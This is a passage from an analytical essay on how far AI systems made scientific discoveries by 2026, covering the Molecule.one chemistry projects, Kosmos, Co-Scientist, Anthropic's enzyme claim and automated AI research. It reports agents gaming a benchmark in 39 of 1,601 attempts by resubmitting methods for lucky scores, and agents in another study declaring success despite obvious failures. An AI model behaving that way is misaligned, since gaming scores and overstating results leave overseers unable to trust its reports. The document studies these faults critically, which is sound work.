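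Chandrasekaran gives Stanford as his affiliation and also works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing power. He worked with Astra for several months and used about 400 million tokens. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he had earlier said that in such work the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

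Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* summarises the preprint's acknowledged gaps. The preprint covers gravity without matter, makes no prediction that anyone can currently measure and relies at one point on an argument that a footnote calls heuristic. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации* (2026) describes another objection, that the preprint assumes as an axiom that physical laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but does not show that a consistent theory satisfying all its axioms exists. Without such a proof, finite answers would not be enough to establish a quantum theory of gravity.

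Most of the physicists and mathematicians quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* are unimpressed by the preprint. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London says that the work solves none of the serious problems, though he supports a rival theory. Woit calls it worthless and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer says that it contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. None of these reactions is a full peer review, but for now the preprint does not qualify as a major discovery.

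Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, points out that the preprint contains work that would have taken years before AI and presumably took only months. Other physicists still have to check it by reading it, and Lean can't verify the preprint's physical assumptions.

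## Evidence from laboratory science

A computer can check a long proof in Lean overnight, but chemists and biologists mostly have to check their ideas by experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the almost free checks available in mathematics and program search with biomedical tests, which are slow, costly and only partly informative.

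Suppose a biologist gives an idea a 10% chance of being right. Her experiment comes out positive for 80% of correct ideas and 20% of wrong ones. One positive result raises the chance to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%, provided the errors are unrelated. If each experiment takes a month, she needs three months to become fairly confident about one idea.

Failed experiments are also hard to interpret. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, a chemical has spoiled or the cells were unsuitable, so it is easy to discard a good idea by mistake. A system that learns from laboratory results also gets far fewer of them than AlphaEvolve did. Zitnik and colleagues write that agents in biomedicine will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback while keeping track of a project for days to months. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but Zitnik and colleagues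 consider demonstrations of the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis still often anecdotal.

### The reaction that Gemini and Maria found

Chemistry falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily ideas can be tested, because robots can run hundreds of tiny reactions at once. On 30 November 2026, the chemistry company Molecule.one announced that it and Google DeepMind had used AI to find a new chemical process in 31 days. They had connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, a Molecule.one platform that controls a robotic laboratory.

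Earlier robotic laboratories mostly worked towards goals that people had set. In 2023, for example, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave a system 57 materials to make, and it made 36 of them. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a later project in which companies wanted to find out whether AI could come up with a worthwhile idea of its own.

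1. On 2 October, the team asked the system for a new research direction, much as a supervisor might ask a graduate student. They suggested looking for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible. They also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which all the mixing and reacting happens in a single container, to keep costs down.
2. Within three days, the system proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the parts on either side would join directly, carbon to carbon. Many drugs contain structures of this kind.
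3. On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Chemists then adjusted the plan.
4. The robots started two days later, and Maria's models finished analysing the results six days after that. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned.
5. Chemists tested the products themselves and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. One experiment without them had worked.
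6. The chemists ran some checks of their own, then had Gemini and Maria plan another round with a replacement ingredient and different conditions. It succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts.
7. In the last round, the laboratory ran seven one-pot reactions, and six gave the intended result. By 1 November, the team had concluded that the process worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

Nearly all of the 384 experiments had the same flaw, so they were not independent attempts. Running another thousand with the same two ingredients would have achieved almost nothing. The exception was valuable because it differed from the rest and gave the chemists something to build on. Once people had found the problem, the success rate rose from about one in 384 to more than one in three, assuming the team counted successes in the same way throughout.

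The chemists had reviewed the plan and missed the flaw too, so it does not show that the system was worse than an expert at planning. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* confirms that neither people nor the AI had foreseen the problem. The people were better at working out afterwards why the experiments had failed. The system also made mistakes about the contents of papers it cited. The researchers think more computing power would fix some of these weaknesses, but that the agents also need improvement.

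Accounts differ on how much of the idea came from the AI. RBC-Ukraine, citing Molecule.one, reports that the researchers set the task of removing a nitrogen atom, whereas IT之家 and UA.News report that the AI proposed it. If RBC-Ukraine is right, people chose the goal and the AI found a way to reach it, which is much closer to what earlier systems did.

### How new the reaction is

Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the result as a one-pot process for making "carbon-linked drug-like scaffolds". The process first uses reductive amination, a standard reaction, to join an aldehyde to an amine through the amine's nitrogen atom. Nitrogen deletion then removes that atom and leaves a bond between two carbons.

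Chemists already knew how to delete a nitrogen atom from a molecule. UChicago News' *Building molecules like Tinkertoys?* describes how Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago found a reagent that does this without producing the very toxic intermediate that similar processes involve. In the mechanism the group proposed, as described by ChemistryViews, the amine first replaces one part of the reagent. The rest of the reagent then breaks away, leaving a second nitrogen attached to the first. The two nitrogen atoms escape together as nitrogen gas, and the two carbon fragments left behind combine.

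The new contribution is therefore a way to make a known kind of edit in one container on many different starting compounds. Most of the resulting structures do not appear in exactly that form in two large compound catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0, according to *Google DeepMind und Molecule.one entwickeln mit KI in 31 Tagen neuen chemischen Prozess*, an article on the German site Bionity. That suggests the process can produce unusual molecules, but not that any of them will be useful.

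The project's paper calls edits of this kind a "holy grail" of organic chemistry, and Molecule.one calls its result a major discovery. So far, only the method's developers have claimed that it is important. The method is new and promising, but chemists outside the two companies have had little time to try it. If many of them adopt it, they may come to agree.

### An earlier result with OpenAI

Molecule.one had announced a similar project with OpenAI in June, on the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms bonds between carbon and nitrogen. OpenAI says the reaction has historically given low yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of compounds that includes cancer drugs and treatments for infections. The yield is the amount of product as a share of the maximum possible from the starting materials.

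GPT-5.4 suggested that a mild oxidant similar to TEMPO would help. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. When chemists repeated 14 representative reactions by hand on a larger scale, 11 gave higher yields than before, and in eight of those the yield more than doubled.

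Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, says that GPT-5.4 proposed both the topic and the hypothesis. Scientists wrote the prompts, made small corrections to the procedures and gave final approval for the experiments. They also did the manual tests and wrote the paper. According to Byrski, four outside chemists agreed that the result was new enough to publish. That standard is much lower than the one for a major discovery, and the project improved a reaction that chemists already used.

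The three rounds of the nitrogen project included only 487 automated experiments, fewer than a twentieth as many as the sulfonamide project, yet arguably led to the more original result. The comparison is loose because the sulfonamide project used many of its reactions to test how widely the improvement applied. Still, the number of experiments is a poor guide to what a laboratory has achieved. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, observes that essential problems in this field lack the clean measures of success that helped AI progress in protein structure prediction.

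### Kosmos

Edison Scientific's Kosmos analyses data from experiments that people have already run. A scientist gives it a research goal and a dataset, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it starts up to ten tasks, in which agents analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. During an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It finishes by writing three or four reports that link each claim to a paper or a piece of analysis.

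In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretations is only a rough estimate because it corresponds to 11 correct out of 19. But interpretation is usually what turns measurements into a discovery, and Kosmos got it wrong about two times in five. Its links make a statement easier to trace, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports it.

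Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduce conclusions that people had already reached, which makes them useful tests but not discoveries. In one of these cases, researchers had cooled mice by activating certain nerve cells and found that the cooling protected their brains from injury. Kosmos received the researchers' measurements of chemicals in the brain and reached the same explanation they had, that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch, but the data could not settle this because they recorded the amount of each chemical and not how quickly it was made. A different experiment might have settled the question, but Kosmos could not run one.

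Of the other four findings, two add support for existing discoveries, one is a new method of analysis, and one is a mechanism of ageing in nerve cells that Mitchener and colleagues describe as new and medically relevant. Experts in each field ran their own analyses to corroborate the findings, and the groups that worked with Edison rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely new. These ratings are more informative than a company's own opinion, but less informative than the judgement of specialists outside the project.

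The collaborating groups also estimated that they would have needed about six months to produce the findings from a full run. Mitchener and colleagues' other estimate is about four months, based on 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos reads and two hours for each analysis it completes. But an expert would not need to read 1,500 papers to answer most questions, so the second estimate is a better measure of how much work Kosmos did than of how much time it saved.

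### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's AI Co-Scientist specialises in hypotheses. Its agents propose ideas, debate them and improve the better ones, and a tournament ranks the ideas using chess-style ratings. *Google AI 'co-scientist' can reduce early hypothesis generation from weeks to days* (Buntz, 2025) describes three tests from Google's original paper. In one, the system suggested drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and in another, targets for treating liver fibrosis. Laboratory experiments supported both sets of suggestions.

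In the remaining test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Researchers had already reached the same explanation but had not published it. Google contrasted the two days with more than ten years of conventional research. But those years included the experiments that showed the explanation to be correct, and Co-Scientist ran no experiments. The researchers were also unusually well placed to ask Co-Scientist the right question, because they already knew the answer.

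Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, alternates between searching the literature and analysing experimental data. Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment on the essay, Robin proposed a test using retinal cells taken directly from tissue and fragments of light-sensing cells, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to obtain. Success with these substitutes is weaker evidence that the treatment would work in an eye.

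*Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026, after peer review. Google DeepMind (2026) has since made Co-Scientist available to individual researchers, with filters meant to block dangerous requests. The leukaemia drugs and the eye treatment are still candidates. Laboratory experiments can justify a clinical trial, but only the trial can show whether patients benefit.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

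In September, Anthropic claimed the first discovery from a molecular biology laboratory it set up in 2026, a DNA pattern that surrounds a known enzyme. Claude agents there read about difficult problems and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test by experiment. MIT Technology Review reports that the agents found the pattern in 21 hours. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

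The chairman and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the widely shared post saying that finds like this are often the easy part. Researchers still have to learn what the enzyme does and how to put it to use. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, 25 years before Doudna and Charpentier showed how to turn the system into a tool. Narrowing millions of sequences to one worth studying is still useful, but experiments on the enzyme's function will show how important the find is.

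Its novelty is also in dispute. In September 2026, the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group already knew of the system, even if nobody had published a description of it. More seriously, the group's findings may have reached the agents. Records of what the agents read could show whether this happened during the 21 hours, but not whether the model had already learned about the system in training. Buckmaster raised the same uncertainty about his Navier–Stokes drafts.

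### How much people contributed

The table sets out who did what in each case and how far outsiders have accepted the result.

| Case | Who chose the question? | Who ran the tests? | Was it new? | What have others concluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen deletion | The AI, with some guidance, by most accounts | Robots, with further tests by chemists | The combined process, but not the deletion | Too recent for outside chemists to have tested it widely |
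| Sulfonamide coupling | GPT-5.4 | Robots, then chemists by hand | An improvement to a known reaction | Four chemists found it new enough to publish, the company says |
| Kosmos | Scientists | Scientists, before Kosmos started | Four of seven findings, at least in part | Collaborators rated the valuable findings moderately to completely new |
| Co-Scientist | Scientists | Laboratory staff | The bacterial mechanism was already known to the researchers | *Nature* accepted the paper |
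| Robin | Scientists | Laboratory staff | A candidate treatment | *Nature* accepted the paper |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | Anthropic, at least in outline | Anthropic's scientists | Disputed | Some biologists consider it exaggerated |

The philosopher Petr Jedlička writes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that a scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That is roughly true of the data analysis in Kosmos. In the other cases people also ran experiments, and in the nitrogen project they found the fault that had ruined most of the first round.

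The chemistry projects are the best evidence that AI can choose a reasonable topic. None of the six cases has yet produced a result that independent specialists widely regard as a major discovery, whereas recent work in mathematics has. This is only weak evidence that the systems cannot make major discoveries, because in medicine it can take years to find out whether a result is important. A drug that an AI system proposed in 2025 could still prove to be a major discovery.

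### What limits the pace of biology

Blekhman argues that better thinking would not speed up biology much. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission, even when the first application succeeds. Recruiting volunteers for a clinical study can take years. Researchers have to grow cells, breed mice with the right genes and sometimes wait for the mice to grow old. They also need approval for work on people, animals and dangerous microbes, and legal agreements to share data and materials. Universities take years to train scientists.

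He supports the argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster, the time the whole project takes, as a share of the original time, is

(1 − f) + f/s.

Blekhman supposes that reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time. Even if AI did them 100 times faster, the project would still take about 95% as long.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. To save time elsewhere, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approvals in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. This supports Blekhman's claim about where the delays are, but it also shows that money and planning can remove some of them. Universities could shorten their approval process too, but a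 study of aging in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

These limits, like the slow human helpers Barnett and Gillen point to, affect how many discoveries AI makes and how soon, more than whether it can make one. Forecasters need to answer Blekhman's argument if they expect AI to compress decades of biology into a few years, but not if they expect only an occasional major discovery.

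### Getting more from each experiment

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same. Better ideas could shrink it, because a scientist who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. For example, a hypothetical 100-week project might spend 60 weeks on twelve rounds of experiments.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Funding and approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 5 weeks | 60 weeks | 35 weeks | 100 weeks |
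| Thinking 100 times faster | Less than a day | 60 weeks | 35 weeks | 95 weeks |
| Half as many rounds of experiments | 5 weeks | 30 weeks | 35 weeks | 70 weeks |

Thinking well enough to skip half the experiments saves 30 weeks, compared with five weeks from thinking faster. To achieve the larger saving, AI has to choose experiments better than the people it helps, or at least improve their choices. A system that produces mediocre ideas very quickly would lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

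Chemists already choose experiments with the help of fairly simple programs that need nothing like a chemist's general ability. In active learning, a model predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks experiments that should be especially informative, and the chemists use the results to update it. *Applying Active Learning toward Building a Generalizable Model for Ni Photoredox Cross-Electrophile Coupling* (Souza, 2025) applies this approach to a fairly new family of reactions that drug companies use, for which the literature contained relatively little data. A closely related method, Bayesian optimisation, searches for the conditions that give the best result by testing both conditions that look promising and conditions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

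Molecule.one claims, in the title of one of its 2025 papers about finding molecules that bind to a target, ten times as many hits at between a third and a tenth of the cost. The company also says that Maria predicts the outcomes of reactions up to three times as accurately as GPT-6 Astra. These are a company's claims about its own product, and "up to" may refer to a favourable case. If they are true, a specialised model with good laboratory records can choose experiments better than a far more general one.

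Choosing experiments carefully can also take longer. Programs of this kind often pick one experiment, wait for the result and then pick the next. If each experiment takes a week, 20 in sequence take 20 weeks, while a robot might run 384 at once in a single week. Careful selection is therefore most useful where each experiment is expensive or uses scarce material, as in work with animals. When chemistry experiments are cheap, a laboratory may do better to run a large and varied batch, as long as the experiments do not all share an ingredient that might fail.

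Selection also depends on knowing which predictions to trust, and leading language models did this poorly on the SciPredict benchmark. The reader who commented on Robin suggests that whenever a laboratory tests a system's top-ranked candidates, it also test two or three lower-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates do no better over many such tests, the ranking is not saving any experiments.

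## Evidence from the automation of AI research

If slow tests were the main obstacle to automated discovery, agents should do much better at AI research, where tests are faster, than at biology. In the most thorough independent test so far, agents could run the AI research experiments without help but could not turn them into a worthwhile paper.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents therefore could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data that a model for numerical tables receives.

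Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The papers' own authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. This fits a wider trend reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had mastered the benchmark for this task. The human authors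 also found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas did not work. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly after small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

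Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents lacked the judgment to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. A poor choice of question can't explain their failures, because people had already chosen the questions. Forecasters who expect people to choose the questions and AI to do the rest may underestimate how much judgment that work requires.

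The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the test could not distinguish a reviewer that can tell good papers from bad ones from a reviewer that rejects everything. Some of the novelty checks that Liu and colleagues tested rejected nearly everything.

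Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their choice of model or software had caused the poor results. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a suitable set of real data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

People intervened in the main runs three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released the reviews so that others can judge. A larger limitation is the very small sample of two papers. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, and earlier trials without extended reasoning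 produced much worse papers, so newer models may well do better.

### Earlier attempts at whole papers

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to automate AI research with models from 2025. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and judged the results, while Claude models wrote and ran the code. People set the areas to search, chose four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas drew on, stopped most of the failing experiments and helped edit the final text.

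Three of the attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, does not work well. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems to be first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the 253 other valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring faults:

- using familiar tools from the training data, even when the instructions named others
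- simplifying a difficult experiment until it no longer tested the original idea
- losing track of earlier decisions
- declaring success despite obvious failures
- knowing too little about the field
- showing poor taste in the design of experiments

In one attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two published planning methods, but the training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps. The agent treated the timeout as a fault in the design and switched to a simpler, standard design. Even if the new program had run perfectly, it would not have tested the idea of combining the two methods.

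Some of these faults seem easier to fix than others. Keeping a file of settings and a log of past work helped the agents remember their decisions, though the logs became hard to manage as they grew. In Kirgis and colleagues' later test, the agents still forgot instructions and chose poor experiments. But they no longer declared success too readily, and they gave up their more exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them.

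Sakana AI submitted three papers by an older system, its AI Scientist, to a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One passed peer review with scores high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* explains that people supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. The system did everything in between, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript.

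Workshops of this kind accept 60–70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted. Main conferences accept 20–30%, and Sakana AI itself judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. In March 2026, *Nature* published a paper by the system's developers describing the system, not one of the system's own manuscripts. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026) warns in its abstract that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature.

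Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted. The AI Scientist, like Trehan and Chopra's agents, showed that AI could carry a modest project from idea to manuscript in 2025, but not that it could do so reliably.

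### Anthropic's automation index

AI companies have far more evidence about automated research than outsiders do, but they choose what to measure and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch AI designed the scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

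Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Such records may not show how much correction a task needed or whether the result was good. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to rate the work, and those models could be too generous to work by other copies of Claude.

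The share of work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time and Claude did that work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, not counting Claude's help with the rest. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. One reason may be that work piles up elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

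Anthropic has also measured research judgment more directly, by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, at least on single decisions. However, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test made many sensible small decisions and still pursued a bad plan for days.

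Another common method is to ask staff how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access, which may allow better checks.

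### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on several measurements that run to July or August 2026. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. This count includes agents running in parallel and presumably those whose work nobody used. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore interprets the figure as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

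The success rate of agents on researchers' tasks is more informative. An AI classifier examined the agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

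OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly change the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Success rates can also rise because researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate.

The figure for interventions could overstate or understate human involvement, because one intervention might be a five-second clarification and another might supply the idea that made the task succeed. The supervisor's time per result would be a better measure of automation, but OpenAI does not report it. It does report that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. The company's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month since January 2025, but they had much more computing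 power.

### Automated alignment researchers and 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents directly with human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The team chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as flattering users or stating known falsehoods, and looked for ways to train each one out of small models.

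For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods and other agents' results, wrote a description of a new method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the original result and a perfect one the method had closed on each. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would give 20%, while failing to improve on even one benchmark would give zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

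The agents were compared with 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest heavily favored the agents. They could see their scores and try again, whereas the people could not test or improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would come out about eight points too high and the best of four human ideas about three points too high. The agents would then appear to win by about five points.

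Luck does not fully explain the agents' results, because their top method also beat the untrained model on an additional, unseen benchmark for each behaviour. However, this test did not compare the method with the human ideas.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. A good starting direction apparently matters little when a benchmark can score 150 attempts in two days.

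Chen and colleagues also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but a system more prone to cheating might also be better at hiding it.

They then had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet had spent that time optimising for the same audit, so the score may overstate how much it improved the model.

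All of this depended on a good measure of the behaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such measure and are hard for people to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the feedback from better AI to AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. It is strong enough if

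r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, e is the effect of AI capability on research effort, and c is the effect of software efficiency on capability.

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and estimate c at about 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They have almost no direct evidence about e, but calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then have to increase research effort by about 15%.

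Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Spread over 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is

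4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point.

This is well short of 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would give only 2–4% per point. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold growth. Changing only that input lowers the threshold to about 7%, below 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

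An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In this model, the feedback depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms. AI could in principle improve rapidly at those while improving slowly at most other work. That would be an extreme case of AI research being automated first, by systems still below expert level in many fields.

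### Comparison with mathematics and laboratory science

The three fields differ in how exact the checker is, how long a test takes and how much judgment the AI system had to use.

| | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exact is the checker? | Exact, once a proof is in Lean | A benchmark gives a definite score, but the score is noisy and may measure the wrong thing | Noisy, and a failed experiment is hard to interpret |
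| How long does a test take? | 17 hours to translate and check the Navier–Stokes proof | About 30 minutes for a small model, months for a new generation of models | Days for reactions run by robots, months or years for animals and patients |
| How much judgment does the system need? | Often little, once the problem is stated | Little if a benchmark defines success, a great deal if it does not | A great deal, with people diagnosing the failures so far |
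| What is the best public result? | Solutions to famous problems | Better scores on benchmarks that people chose | A new process built on known reactions, and candidate drugs |

An exact checker seems to matter more than speed in making a field easy to automate, because a system can use it to verify its own results. Many experiments in AI research are faster than the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof, yet AI systems have made their major discoveries in mathematics.

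The clearest evidence comes from AI research, because Chen and colleagues' study and Kirgis and colleagues' both used agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents beat ideas from experienced researchers when they had a benchmark to optimise, but experts rejected their work when the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The studies also differed in their software and number of agents, and beating an untested idea is easier than satisfying an expert reviewer. Even so, AI research seems to involve at least two kinds of work, one much easier to automate than the other.

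It is less certain that open-ended AI research is harder than mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved only 14% of the unsolved problems in OpenProblemBench. If Opus 4.8 could answer 14% of open questions in AI well enough to publish, it would have a 74% chance of failing on both of two questions. The reviewers' comments show that neither paper was close to publishable, but two papers are too few to establish a success rate.

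The models and budgets also differed greatly. The strongest mathematical results came from later, unreleased models. At public prices, the text that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, over 2,000 times the $3,000 budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent. Nobody has reported giving 10,000 agents an open-ended question in AI research, though the agents that left half their budget unspent might not have been able to use more.

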